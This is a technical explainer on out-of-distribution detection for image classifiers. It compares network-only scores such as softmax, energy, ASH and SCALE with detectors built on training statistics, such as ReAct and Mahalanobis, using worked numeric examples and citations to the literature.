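# Out-of-distribution detection with and without training data, and why the difference shows most on distant images

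## What a detector does and what data it may use

An image classifier assigns every image it receives to one of a fixed set of classes, even when the image belongs to none of them. For example, a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, will assign a picture of an apple to one of those ten classes, sometimes with high confidence. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of flagging such images before anyone acts on the label. Images that belong to the network's classes are in-distribution (ID). The problem matters in fields such as medicine, where a model with a fixed list of diagnoses must pick one even for a condition absent from its training data, as Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*.

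Some detectors need only the trained network. Others also need statistics of its training images, and whoever runs the network may not have those images. These statistics tend to help most on images that look very unlike the training set. But on some networks and some kinds of distant image, detectors without them do better, so it is worth checking the network before choosing a detector.

### Features, logits and the score

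A classification network works in two stages. A long stack of layers turns the image into a vector of numbers, the features *z*. The last layer is linear: it multiplies the features by a weight matrix *W* and adds a bias *b*, which gives one number per class. These numbers are the logits:

ℓ = *Wz* + *b*

The backbone is the architecture that produces the features. ResNet-50, a common backbone, produces 2,048 features. When trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, it also produces 1,000 logits. The softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that sum to one, which users read as class probabilities. These probabilities cover only the known classes, so there is no entry for "something else".

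A detector computes one number from the image, the score *S*(*x*), and compares it with a threshold λ. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) accepts the image as ID if *S*(*x*) ≥ λ and flags it as OOD otherwise. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark of detection methods, uses the opposite convention, in which high scores mean OOD. Either convention works as long as the direction of the inequality matches it.

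Most of these detectors are post-hoc, meaning an engineer adds them to a finished network without retraining it, so the network's accuracy on familiar images doesn't change. The engineer sets the threshold separately, usually so that the detector accepts a high share of ID images, such as 95% (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025, *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection*). At 95%, the detector wrongly flags one ID image in twenty, however good its score is.

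### Measuring detection

Two measures are the most common in the literature. One is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which needs no threshold. As *OpenOOD* (2022), the benchmark's first version, explains, AUROC equals the chance that a random ID image gets a more ID-like score than a random OOD image. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

Suppose three ID images score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, and three OOD images score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair an ID image with an OOD image. The ID image at 0.9 scores higher than all three OOD images, and the ID images at 0.5 and 0.4 each score higher than the two OOD images at 0.3 and 0.2. The ID image therefore scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of about 78%.

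FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95%, is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts at a single threshold, the one that accepts 95% of ID images. Lower is better. To accept at least 95% of only three ID images, the detector must accept all three, so the threshold is 0.4. The detector then also accepts one of the three OOD images, the one at 0.6, so FPR@95 is 33%.

Some papers compute the reverse quantity under the same name. They set the threshold to catch 95% of the OOD images and count how many ID images they flag. In the example, catching all three OOD images means rejecting every score up to 0.6. This also rejects two of the three ID images, so the same scores now give 67%. Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, found that papers cite one another while switching between the two versions without explanation.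 A paper's definition does not always make clear which version it uses. Zhang and colleagues call OOD images the positive class, which, read literally, implies the reverse version. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical imaging benchmarks that follows the same framework, also calls OOD images positive, but it measures the error at the threshold that accepts 95% of the ID data. AUROC does not have this problem, because swapping the two groups and flipping the score leaves it unchanged.

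The gap between two detectors can also be much larger on one measure than on the other. *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Kim, Yoon and Jin, 2026) tested ReAct and VRA, two methods that truncate extreme feature values, on the EfficientNet-B1 backbone. Their AUROCs were nearly equal, at 77.7% and 78.3%, but their FPR@95 values were 85.4% and 74.7%, a gap of more than ten points at a threshold a user might set.

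Results also depend heavily on which OOD images the test contains. Near-OOD images closely resemble the training images. For a CIFAR-10 network, a small colour photograph of a bottle is near-OOD because the class is new but the picture still shows one everyday object. Far-OOD images, such as handwritten digits, bear little resemblance to the training images. Benchmarks label whole datasets as near-OOD or far-OOD, based either on their content or on how hard they are to detect.

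The standard definition that Zhang and colleagues use depends on class, not image quality, so a blurry photograph of a dog is still ID for a network with a dog class. Medical researchers often define OOD differently. In *DIsoN*, Wagner, Saha and colleagues (2025) count artefacts from a badly taken scan as OOD patterns alongside unknown diseases. Results from one field therefore do not carry over directly to the other.

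### Four permissions

Detectors differ in whether they may retrain the network, use OOD images, use training images, and use the labels of those training images. Papers often summarize these four separate permissions in one word, usually one ending in "-free".

*Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), divides methods into "training-driven" and "training-agnostic", mainly by whether they retrain the network. Among the training-driven methods, LogitNorm holds the logit vector to a constant length during training and uses no OOD images. Outlier Exposure uses an auxiliary collection of OOD images and trains the network to spread its probabilities evenly over the classes for each one.

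Researchers can also use OOD images after training, to choose the settings of a post-hoc detector. Krumpl and colleagues tuned these settings on held-out in-distribution and OOD images. Zhang and colleagues prepared a set of OOD validation images for tuning that shared no classes with the test images, because earlier work had often tuned on the test images.

A detector may have access to training images without their labels. The original Mahalanobis detector needs labels because it computes an average feature vector for each class and measures how far a test image lies from the closest one. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) replaces the class averages with a single average over all images. This "label-free" version still needs a set of unlabelled ID images. A nearest-neighbour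 detector, which measures the distance to the closest stored training features, can also work without labels.

Labels may matter less when the backbone is strong. A second label-free detector from Barkley and colleagues, using the large pretrained vision model DINOv3-L as its backbone, distinguished CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 94.3%. This is close to earlier results from fine-tuned networks, but those networks were retrained with labels and used different backbones, so the comparison does not isolate what the labels contributed.

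The table lists what several methods need beyond an ordinary trained classifier, not counting anything used for tuning. Maximum softmax probability, the simplest detector, uses the largest softmax value as its score.

| Method | Retraining | OOD images | Training images | Training labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | no | no | no | no |
| Nearest neighbours | no | no | yes | no |
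| Mahalanobis, one overall average | no | no | yes | no |
| Mahalanobis, one average per class | no | no | yes | yes |
| LogitNorm | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Outlier Exposure | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The usual terms obscure these differences. Krumpl and colleagues call the 21 detectors in their study "sample-free", meaning that they use no OOD samples. But some of them, including Mahalanobis, nearest neighbours and ViM (which combines the logits with a measurement on the features), need statistics that the study computed from the ImageNet training images.

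"Training-free" has at least two meanings in papers from the same year. *Prototype Fusion* (Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean that nobody retrains the network. The method still requires labelled ID images from the training data, whose features it averages by class at several layers. The pathology detector of Kahya and colleagues is training-free in the same sense. It doesn't change the underlying model, but it builds its reference for each diagnosis from a text description and one labelled slide. Kim and colleagues instead use "training-free" to mean that a method uses no training data or training labels.

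The labels "post-hoc" and "training-agnostic" don't show whether a detector needs training data. Lu and colleagues apply both labels to maximum softmax probability and to nearest neighbours. Wang and colleagues overgeneralise when they write that training-agnostic methods rely on access to all the training data. That is true of nearest neighbours in its basic form, but a detector that uses only the softmax output needs none.

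### Network-only and statistics-based detectors

In this report, a post-hoc detector is network-only if it computes its score from only the test image and the network's weights, and statistics-based if its score also uses quantities estimated from the training set. Gupta, Balia and colleagues (2025) make nearly the same distinction in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning*, classifying eight of the fourteen detectors they test as "data-agnostic" and six as "data-dependent".

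ReAct is hard to classify. It clips large features at a ceiling set to a percentile of the values seen on training images. Gupta and colleagues list it mainly with methods that work at test time and mark the ceiling as an extra calibration step, while Kim and colleagues group it with methods that depend on training data. Under the definitions above, it is statistics-based, although the statistic is a single number.

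Network-only detectors and detectors that use training data can both work on either features or logits. ClaFR, the detector of Wang and colleagues, measures how much of a feature vector lies in a particular subspace. It is network-only because it derives that subspace from the weights of the last layer rather than from training statistics. Such a detector still depends indirectly on the training data, since training produced the weights, but it has no information about the training images beyond what the weights retain. The definitions cover only the score. Setting a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images requires some ID images for either kind of detector.

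Statistics-based detectors differ widely in how much data they must store. Wagner and colleagues separate methods such as nearest neighbours, which store the training features wherever the model runs, from methods that store only a summary of those features. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, at four bytes per number, a full set of training features takes about 10 gigabytes, while the class averages and shared covariance matrix that Mahalanobis needs take about 25 megabytes. A hospital that could never receive the training set might well accept the smaller file, if the developer made one before shipping the model.

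### Why the training data may be missing

The developer and the user are often different organisations. Wagner and colleagues describe a company that trains a diagnostic model and delivers it to a hospital. The hospital doesn't receive the training images because the database is too large to ship, the company considers it proprietary, or privacy law forbids the transfer. Users of large pretrained models can be in a similar position. Barkley and colleagues note that class labels are often unavailable for such models, especially language models, which are trained on huge unlabelled collections of text.

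Researchers disagree over whether features are safer to share than images. *Task Agnostic and Post-hoc Unseen Distribution Detection* (2022) presents a detector that keeps only the features of the training data, and argues that this minimises the privacy risk. Wagner and colleagues rule out sharing either features or images, on privacy and regulatory grounds. A user bound by this stricter rule cannot use nearest neighbours, even though the method would require sharing only features.

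Kim and colleagues and Wang and colleagues also give privacy as their reason for designing detectors that need no training data. Both groups tested their detectors on ImageNet and CIFAR, whose training images anyone can download, so the experiments show what a detector can achieve with only the network but do not reproduce the conditions at a hospital. Detectors may also perform worse without the data. Kim and colleagues report that their method ties or beats activation-shaping methods (those that clip, prune or rescale the features) that use training data, but they acknowledge that it still trails methods that measure distances between features.

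Relying on training data is also difficult when a model changes after deployment. In continual learning, a network learns new classes one batch at a time, and much of the earlier data may be gone by the time the next batch arrives. Each update also shifts the features, so averages computed before it no longer describe where the old classes lie. A network-only detector stores no statistics that an update could make outdated. Wang and colleagues make this point about ClaFR, which an engineer can rebuild from the new weights without the training data.

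Gupta and colleagues measured the effect by pairing their fourteen detectors with fifteen methods of continual learning. On CIFAR-100 split into ten batches, simple scores based on the network's outputs were the most reliable under most learning methods. Mahalanobis scored substantially lower in almost all settings, even though the researchers updated its statistics after every batch. The OOD images came from CIFAR-100 classes that the network had not yet learned. These are near-OOD images, so the result does not show how the same detectors would compare on distant ones.

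## Computing a score from the network alone

Network-only detectors use numbers that the classifier already computes. The simplest scores use only the logits. Activation shaping changes the features before the last layer turns them into logits.

### Softmax probability and the largest logit

Maximum softmax probability is the probability that the network assigns to the class it predicts:

*S*(*x*) = maxₖ exp(ℓₖ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

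Training rewards the network for putting nearly all the probability on one class, so an image that resembles the training images should get a more peaked set of probabilities than an unfamiliar one. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) used the highest probability as a score to find both OOD images and ID images that the network labels wrongly. It also showed that this probability is misleading as a measure of confidence on its own, since wrong predictions and OOD images can get high values too. But a detector only needs ID images to generally score higher than OOD images. If most ID images get 0.99 and most OOD images get 0.95, a threshold of 0.97 separates them.

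The score depends only on the gaps between logits. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the exponential of the largest logit gives

*S*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−gap))

where the sum runs over all the other classes, and each gap is the largest logit minus the logit of that class. In a network with three classes, logits of (5, 1, 0) have gaps of 4 and 5, so the score is 1 / (1 + 0.018 + 0.007), or 0.976. Logits of (10, 6, 5) have the same gaps and therefore the same score, although every logit is higher by five. Softmax discards the overall level of the logits.

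Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, left out the softmax and used the largest logit itself as the score:

*S*(*x*) = maxₖ ℓₖ

Their reason was a problem with softmax scores in networks that have many similar classes, as ImageNet networks do. A clear photograph of a dog might get a logit of 10 for each of two similar breeds and 0 for a third class. Softmax splits the probability between the two breeds, so the dog scores only 0.5, even though the only uncertainty is about the breed. It ranks below an OOD image with logits of (5, 1, 0), which scores 0.98. Scoring by the largest logit ranks the dog higher, with 10 against 5 for the OOD image.

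Hendrycks and colleagues found almost no difference between the two scores on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes overlap little. For a network trained on the scene categories of Places365, using the largest logit raised the average AUROC from 76.0% to 85.8%. The largest logit also suits networks that can give one image several labels, because these networks have no softmax over the classes.

### Energy

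The energy score combines all the logits and keeps their overall level. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, took the name from a family of models in which low energy marks a likely input. They defined the energy of an image as

*E*(*x*) = −*T* log Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ / *T*)

and used −*E*(*x*) as the score, so that ID images score higher. The temperature *T* is usually 1. The score is then the log-sum-exp of the logits: take the exponential of each logit, add them up and take the logarithm. The result is always a little above the largest logit. Logits of (5, 1, 0) give 5.02 and logits of (10, 6, 5) give 10.02, so energy separates two images that softmax scores equally.

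Liu and colleagues derived an identity that explains the difference. The logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the largest logit minus the energy score. For the logits (5, 1, 0), this is 5 − 5.025 = −0.025, which is the logarithm of 0.976. Both the largest logit and the energy score tend to be higher for ID images than for OOD images, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of that gap.

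In one example from a CIFAR-10 network, a CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number had softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99 but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. The advantage of energy was less clear over the whole set of house numbers, where it cut FPR@95 from 48.5% to 35.6% but had a slightly lower AUROC than softmax (91.0% against 91.9%).

Liu and colleagues argue that training itself gives familiar images high energy scores. The usual training loss for an image with true class *y* is

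loss = −ℓ*ᵧ* + log Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

Lowering the cross-entropy loss raises the logit of the true class and lowers the others. The log-sum-exp is close to the largest logit, which is usually that of the true class, so some researchers conclude that training raises the energy score of the training images overall. But adding the same number to every logit leaves the loss unchanged, because its two terms shift by equal and opposite amounts. The logits (10, 6, 5) and (5, 1, 0) therefore give the same loss, although their energy scores differ by 5. Whether familiar images get larger logits has to be measured on each network.

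The energy score is usually close to the largest logit. On ResNet-50, Kim and colleagues found that the largest logit makes up on average 98% of the energy score for ID images and 92% for OOD images. The remainder equals the negative logarithm of the maximum softmax probability, so it grows as the network becomes less certain. With two logits tied at 10 and a third at 0, the energy score is 10.69, so the remainder is 0.69. With 1,000 classes, it can be as large as 6.9. The remainder tends to make OOD images easier to mistake for ID images.

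Measurements in the supplement to *GEN*, a paper on an entropy-based score, fit this account. *GEN* computed energy from only the largest logits and varied how many were included. Including more logits made detection worse on most of the six ImageNet classifiers tested. The exception was ViT-B/16, a transformer backbone.

Energy scores also depend on which class the network predicts. Some classes get larger logits than others on ID images, even when the evidence in the image is no stronger. An OOD image assigned to one of these classes can get a high score just because the class's logits tend to be large. *TriScore* (2026) subtracts the average logits of ID images before computing the energy. Estimating that average requires ID images, so the corrected score can't be computed from the network alone.

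### Generalized entropy

Some commercial models return only class probabilities. Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023), in *GEN*, designed a score for this case. They sort the probabilities from largest to smallest, keep the top *M*, and compute

*S*(*x*) = −Σₘ *p*ₘ^γ (1 − *p*ₘ)^γ

with γ between 0 and 1. The sum is a generalized entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread. It is zero when one class has all the probability, and the minus sign gives confident predictions the higher score.

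A small γ makes the score very sensitive to small changes in a top probability near 100%. Suppose the top probability of a two-class network falls from 99.9% to 99%. Shannon entropy, the standard measure, rises from about 1% to 8% of its maximum, while generalized entropy with γ = 0.1 rises from 58% to 72% of its maximum. This sensitivity is useful because networks give very high probabilities to many images, both ID and OOD, so much of the difference between the two groups is among probabilities close to 100%.

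The same sensitivity causes trouble when there are many classes. Suppose 900 unlikely classes each have a probability of one in a million. Their combined probability is less than 0.1%, but with γ = 0.1 they add about 226 to the sum, while no single class can add more than 0.87. If their probabilities fell to one in ten million, the sum would drop by about 46, although the prediction would be practically the same. Summing over only the *M* most probable classes removes this noise. The authors settled on *M* = 100 and γ = 0.1 for ImageNet.

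GEN gives the logits (5, 1, 0) and (10, 6, 5) the same score because it uses only the probabilities. Even so, its average AUROC over the six ImageNet classifiers was 85.7%, compared with 80.1% for energy. Energy did slightly better on ViT-B/16. The level of the logits therefore helps detection on some networks and hurts it on others.

Temperature can also affect these scores. Engineers sometimes divide all the logits by a constant, the temperature, so that the probabilities match the network's observed accuracy, and they may build that constant into the last layer. This does not change the ranking by largest logit, but it can change the ranking by softmax, energy or GEN. On the Swin transformer, the supplement to *GEN* reports an average AUROC for maximum softmax probability of 78.0% at a temperature of 0.2 and 88.5% at a temperature of 2. A user who receives a finished network may not know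 which temperature its developer chose.

### LogitGap

Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed LogitGap, the average gap between the largest logit and the others. With the logits sorted from largest to smallest,

*S*(*x*) = (1 / (*N* − 1)) Σⱼ (ℓ₁ − ℓⱼ), for *j* = 2 to *N*

CLIP compares images with text and can use a list of class names as its classes. Its average logits were similar for ID and OOD images, but ID images had a higher maximum logit and lower logits for the other classes.

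LogitGap preserves the size of large gaps between logits, which softmax compresses. Logits of (10, 0, 0) and (20, 0, 0) both have a softmax maximum above 0.9999, but their LogitGap scores are 10 and 20. Like softmax, LogitGap ignores the overall level of the logits, so (5, 1, 0) and (10, 6, 5) both score 4.5. When *N* covers all the classes, the score is the largest logit minus the average logit, multiplied by a constant, so it can improve on the largest logit only to the extent that the average logit varies between images.

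Liang and colleagues found that the smallest logits mostly add noise, so they keep only the top *N*. Computing the score takes only the network, but to choose *N* they use at most 100 ID images and artificial OOD examples made by mixing and disturbing the features of those images. They also prove that LogitGap has an FPR no higher than softmax's when the softmax temperature exceeds 2(*K* − 1), where *K* is the number of classes. For 1,000 classes, the temperature must exceed 1,998. Ordinary softmax uses 1, so the proof does not cover the usual comparison.

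Other work also suggests that the largest logit alone does not capture all the useful information. Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, combined it with other high logits, choosing how many to use for each network, and reported a lower FPR@95 on ImageNet.

The table shows all five scores for three sets of logits, with every logit included and γ = 0.1 for GEN. Higher values mean the input is more ID-like.

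| Logits | Softmax maximum | Largest logit | Energy score | GEN | LogitGap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1, 0) | 0.976 | 5 | 5.02 | −1.96 | 4.5 |
| (10, 6, 5) | 0.976 | 10 | 10.02 | −1.96 | 4.5 |
| (10, 10, 0) | 0.500 | 10 | 10.69 | −2.08 | 5.0 |

The scores differ most on the tied logits in the last row. Softmax and GEN rank them lowest, while energy and LogitGap rank them highest.

### ReAct and the few large features

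Activation shaping began with an observation in *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) about a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. *ReAct* averaged each of the network's 2,048 features over ID images, and separately over OOD photographs of plant species from iNaturalist. The ID averages were nearly the same from one feature to the next, while the OOD averages varied much more and some were very high. A few features with such high values can raise a logit enough to produce a confident prediction.

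ReAct limits their influence by clipping every feature at a ceiling *c*:

*z*′ = min(*z*, *c*), ℓ′ = *Wz*′ + *b*

The detector then computes a score, usually energy, from the new logits. Sun and colleagues set *c* at the 90th percentile of feature values on ID data, which was 1.00 for this network. Clipping reduced FPR@95 on iNaturalist from 55.7% to 20.4%.

Suppose a familiar image has the features (1, 1, 2, 4) and an OOD image has (0, 0, 1, 7). Both sets add up to 8, so if the predicted class gives every feature a weight of 0.625 and has no bias, both images get a logit of 5. Clipping the features at 3 changes them to (1, 1, 2, 3) and (0, 0, 1, 3), which lowers the logits to about 4.4 and 2.5. The OOD image's logit falls more because more of its total comes from one feature.

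Setting the ceiling too low can make detection worse. At the 65th percentile, the average FPR@95 over four OOD datasets was 74.6%, compared with 58.4% without clipping. Clipping also changes some ID features, and at the 90th percentile it lowered classification accuracy from 75.1% to 73.8%. A user can avoid this loss by classifying with the original features and using the clipped ones only for detection.

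### ASH and SCALE

ReAct cuts the largest features, whereas ASH removes the small ones. Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, find a chosen percentile *p* of the features of the test image itself and set everything below it to zero. They then treat the remaining features in one of three ways:

- ASH-P leaves them as they are.
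- ASH-B gives them all the same value, chosen so that the total is the same as before pruning.
- ASH-S multiplies them by exp(*r*), where *r* is the total before pruning divided by the total after it.

On ImageNet, ASH-S worked best at the 90th percentile, which keeps about 205 of ResNet-50's 2,048 features. The ASH paper argues that large networks produce more detailed features than classification needs, but it does not explain why simplifying them should make OOD images easier to detect.

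Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling for Training-Time and Post-hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection Enhancement*, concluded that the benefit comes from the multiplication and that the pruning does harm. Their method, SCALE, computes the same ratio but keeps every feature:

*r* = (sum of all features) / (sum of the features above the *p*th percentile)

ℓ′ = *W*(exp(*r*) *z*) + *b*

The ratio is smaller when a few features make up most of the total than when many features share it. Suppose only the largest feature counts as above the percentile. The familiar image (1, 1, 2, 4) then has *r* = 8/4 = 2, and the OOD image (0, 0, 1, 7) has *r* = 8/7, about 1.14. Both images have a logit of 5, which SCALE multiplies by exp(2) for the familiar image, giving 36.9, and by exp(8/7) for the OOD image, giving 15.7.

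The next table shows each method applied to the same two images, again with one feature kept after pruning and a weight of 0.625 throughout.

| Method | Logit of the familiar image | Logit of the OOD image |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| ReAct, ceiling of 3 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| ASH-P | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| ASH-B | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| ASH-S | 18.5 | 13.7 |
| SCALE | 36.9 | 15.7 |

Pruning alone gives the OOD image the higher score, because the familiar image loses more of its total. The multiplication in ASH-S more than offsets this loss. Real networks have thousands of features with different weights, so ASH-B doesn't normally produce ties.

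Kim and colleagues found that, after scaling, the largest logit accounts for practically the whole energy score on every backbone they tested. SCALE's score is therefore close to the largest logit multiplied by exp(*r*), which combines the strength of the prediction with how evenly the features share their total. Xu and colleagues say that SCALE never changes the predicted class because it multiplies every feature by the same number. Strictly, this holds only if the biases are equal across classes, since SCALE doesn't multiply the bias.

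### Do OOD images really concentrate their activation?

SCALE works only if individual OOD images have more concentrated features than ID images. ReAct's averages do not establish this because they describe whole datasets. Xu and colleagues give more direct evidence. On ResNet-50, they found clearly higher values of *r* for ImageNet images than for iNaturalist images.

They also offer a mathematical argument, which assumes that features follow a normal distribution with the negative values set to zero, and that the ratio of mean to standard deviation is higher for ID images. Under these assumptions, the strongest features hold a larger share of the total in OOD images for a range of percentiles. Pruning then removes relatively more from ID images, which hurts detection, and scaling raises the logits of ID images relatively more, which helps.

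In *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2026) found that the assumption about the ratio was false in three of the four main setups of the OpenOOD benchmark. The four setups are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class version of ImageNet with ResNet-18, and the full ImageNet with ResNet-50. In the three where the assumption was false, pruning separated ID from OOD images better than scaling did over a broad range of percentiles.

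However, SCALE had a higher AUROC than plain energy in three of the four setups, including at least two where the assumption was false. The researchers tuned the percentile, and scaling may help at the value they chose even when the assumption is false. On CIFAR-10, the fourth setup, SCALE lowered AUROC from 90.0% to 85.2%.

Pruning can help, even on ResNet-50, the network that Xu and colleagues analysed. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Djurisic and colleagues found that removing the smallest 60% of features, with no scaling, raised average AUROC from 86.2% to 89.0%. Guglielmo and Masana also measured a small gain from ASH-P on this network. Concentration in a few features is a useful pattern on ResNet-50, but not a general property of OOD images. The ratio also assumes that no feature is negative, which is false for many newer backbones.

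### Which shaping methods need training images

ASH and SCALE compute everything from the test image once the percentile is set, so both are network-only. Many related methods compare features with values measured on ID images, which makes them statistics-based.

*VRA* (2023) extends ReAct by suppressing very low features as well as very high ones and amplifying those in between. OptFS, from *Towards Optimal Feature-Shaping Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), divides the range of feature values into intervals and gives each interval its own multiplier. Its final version has a closed-form solution that needs no OOD images, but Kim and colleagues note that the multipliers are estimated from training data. They also describe LAPS, which estimates a typical activation range from the training images and adjusts test features to fit it. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature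 Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses a shaping function made of straight segments, with breakpoints at quantiles of the ID features.

Guglielmo and Masana's own method, RAS, sorts the features of each ID image by size and averages the sorted lists into one reference profile. For a test image, it replaces the largest feature with the largest value in the profile, the second largest with the second, and so on. Every image then has the same set of values, and only the positions of the large ones differ, so RAS erases the concentration that SCALE relies on. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, SCALE had a higher AUROC than RAS (90.4% versus 86.6%), but on CIFAR-10, RAS had the higher AUROC (90.2% versus 85.2%).

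| Method | Change to the features | Taken from ID images | Family |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASH | Removes small features; two variants adjust the rest | Nothing | Network-only |
| SCALE | Multiplies all features by exp(*r*) | Nothing | Network-only |
| ReAct | Clips large features | One ceiling | Statistics-based |
| VRA | Suppresses very low and very high features | Thresholds | Statistics-based |
| OptFS | Multiplies each feature by a factor for its size | A list of factors | Statistics-based |
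| LAPS | Adjusts features to a typical range | The typical range | Statistics-based |
| RAS | Replaces the sorted features with a profile | The average profile | Statistics-based |

These statistics are small enough to ship with the network. Even RAS needs only one number per feature, or 2,048 for ResNet-50. But if the developer did not include them, a user without any ID images cannot recover them directly.

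ReAct can avoid using training data by taking its ceiling from the test image's own features. The supplement to *GEN* tested this version with energy on ResNet-50-D. It raised energy's average AUROC only from 71.3% to 71.6%, while the original ReAct reached 77.7%. This is probably because a ceiling set at a percentile of each image's own features always clips the same share of them, whereas a fixed ceiling clips more features in images with unusually large values. On RepVGG, another convolutional backbone, however, the fixed ceiling lowered average AUROC from 76.3% to 65.4%.

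### What the scores depend on

All the network-only scores described so far depend on one image's features and the last layer's weights and biases. For some backbones, those features leave out part of what the network computed. In ResNet-50, each feature is the average of a grid of activations covering different parts of the image, so a grid with one strong response can have the same average as a grid with a weak response everywhere.

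*DAVIS* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) recovers some of this information by replacing each average with the maximum of its grid, or by adding a multiple of the grid's standard deviation to the average. Combining the standard deviation version with SCALE lowered average FPR@95 on ResNet-50 to about 92% of its value with SCALE alone. The combination still needs no training statistics, so a network-only detector can use more than the final features.

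A score computed only from the logits stays the same when the features change in a way that leaves every logit unchanged. ASH and SCALE also use the sizes of the features, but their ratio *r* ignores which features are large. The features (1, 1, 2, 4) and (4, 2, 1, 1) have the same *r*. If the first feature never exceeded 1 on any training image, a value of 4 would be a strong sign that the image is out-of-distribution. The last layer's weights show how much that feature counts towards each class, but not what values it took during training.

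## Computing a score from training-set statistics

Statistics-based detectors check whether a test image's features fit a record of the training features. The main detectors differ in how they summarize that record.

### Mahalanobis distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, treated each class as a cloud of points in feature space and measured how far a test image lies from the nearest cloud. Fitting the detector takes three steps:

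1. Run the training images through the network and save the features and label of each one.
2. Average the features of each class *j* to get its class mean μⱼ.
3. Subtract from each image's features the mean of its own class. The differences *d*ᵢ from all *n* images give one shared covariance matrix, *V* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *d*ᵢ*d*ᵢᵀ.

The covariance matrix describes how widely the features spread around the class means and which features vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance from a test image with features *z* to class *j* is

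*D*ⱼ = (*z* − μⱼ)ᵀ *V*⁻¹ (*z* − μⱼ)

and the score is minus the distance to the nearest class:

*S*(*x*) = −minⱼ *D*ⱼ

Multiplying by the inverse of *V* measures each difference relative to the usual spread in that direction. Suppose a network has two features and two equally common classes, with means (2, 2) and (8, 2). Within each class, the first feature has a variance of 4, the second has a variance of 0.25, and the two are uncorrelated. Images with the features (5, 2) and (2, 5) are both 3 units from the nearest class mean in ordinary distance. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are 3²/4 = 2.25 and 3²/0.25 = 36. The second is larger because a difference of 3 is far more unusual in the second feature than in the first.

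Lee and colleagues justified this model by its link to the softmax. If the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and all classes share one covariance matrix, the class probabilities are exactly a softmax over linear logits. They inferred that the features of a softmax network might be Gaussian. To check this, they assigned test images to the class with the nearest mean, which was about as accurate as the softmax classifier. But the link does not prove that the features are Gaussian. Any factor shared by all the class densities cancels out of the class probabilities, so many other distributions lead to the same softmax.

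The same cancellation explains what the distance adds to the logits. Expanding it gives

*D*ⱼ = *z*ᵀ*V*⁻¹*z* − 2μⱼᵀ*V*⁻¹*z* + μⱼᵀ*V*⁻¹μⱼ

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax, but it still contributes to the distance. In the example, the class means differ only in the first feature, so the output of the matching softmax classifier does not depend on the second. It gives the image at (2, 5) the same probability, 98.9%, as an image at the class mean (2, 2).

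The detector that researchers now call Mahalanobis is simpler than the original. Lee and colleagues also adjusted each test image slightly to bring it closer to its nearest class, and they combined distances from several layers. They chose the layer weights using a validation set that included OOD images. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and images of house numbers as the OOD data, the distance on the final features alone had an FPR@95 of 45.5%, compared with 67.5% for maximum softmax probability. With both additions, the FPR@95 fell to 3.6%.

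*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) notes that researchers have since moved to using only the final features. Adding lower layers does not always help. On BiT, a large residual network trained on ImageNet, *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports an average AUROC of 86.6% with the final features and 56% when lower layers are included.

### How well the features fit the Mahalanobis model

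The detector assumes that each class is Gaussian and that all classes have the same covariance. The second assumption is needed partly because ImageNet has only about 1,280 training images per class. A covariance matrix for 2,048 features has no inverse when it is estimated from so few images, which leaves the distance undefined. Pooling the images' differences from their class means across all 1,000 classes avoids this, but it treats tightly packed and widely spread classes alike.

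Müller and Hein tested both assumptions on transformers trained on ImageNet. The average squared relative deviation of each class's variance from the shared variance was 0.26 for SwinV2-B and 0.24 for DeiT3-B, but only 0.05 for a ViT-B/16 trained with carefully chosen augmentation and regularization. The features of SwinV2-B and DeiT3-B also had far more extreme values than a Gaussian would produce. The detector worked better on the ViT, whose features fit the assumptions. Rescaling every feature vector to the same length made the features of the other two models fit better.

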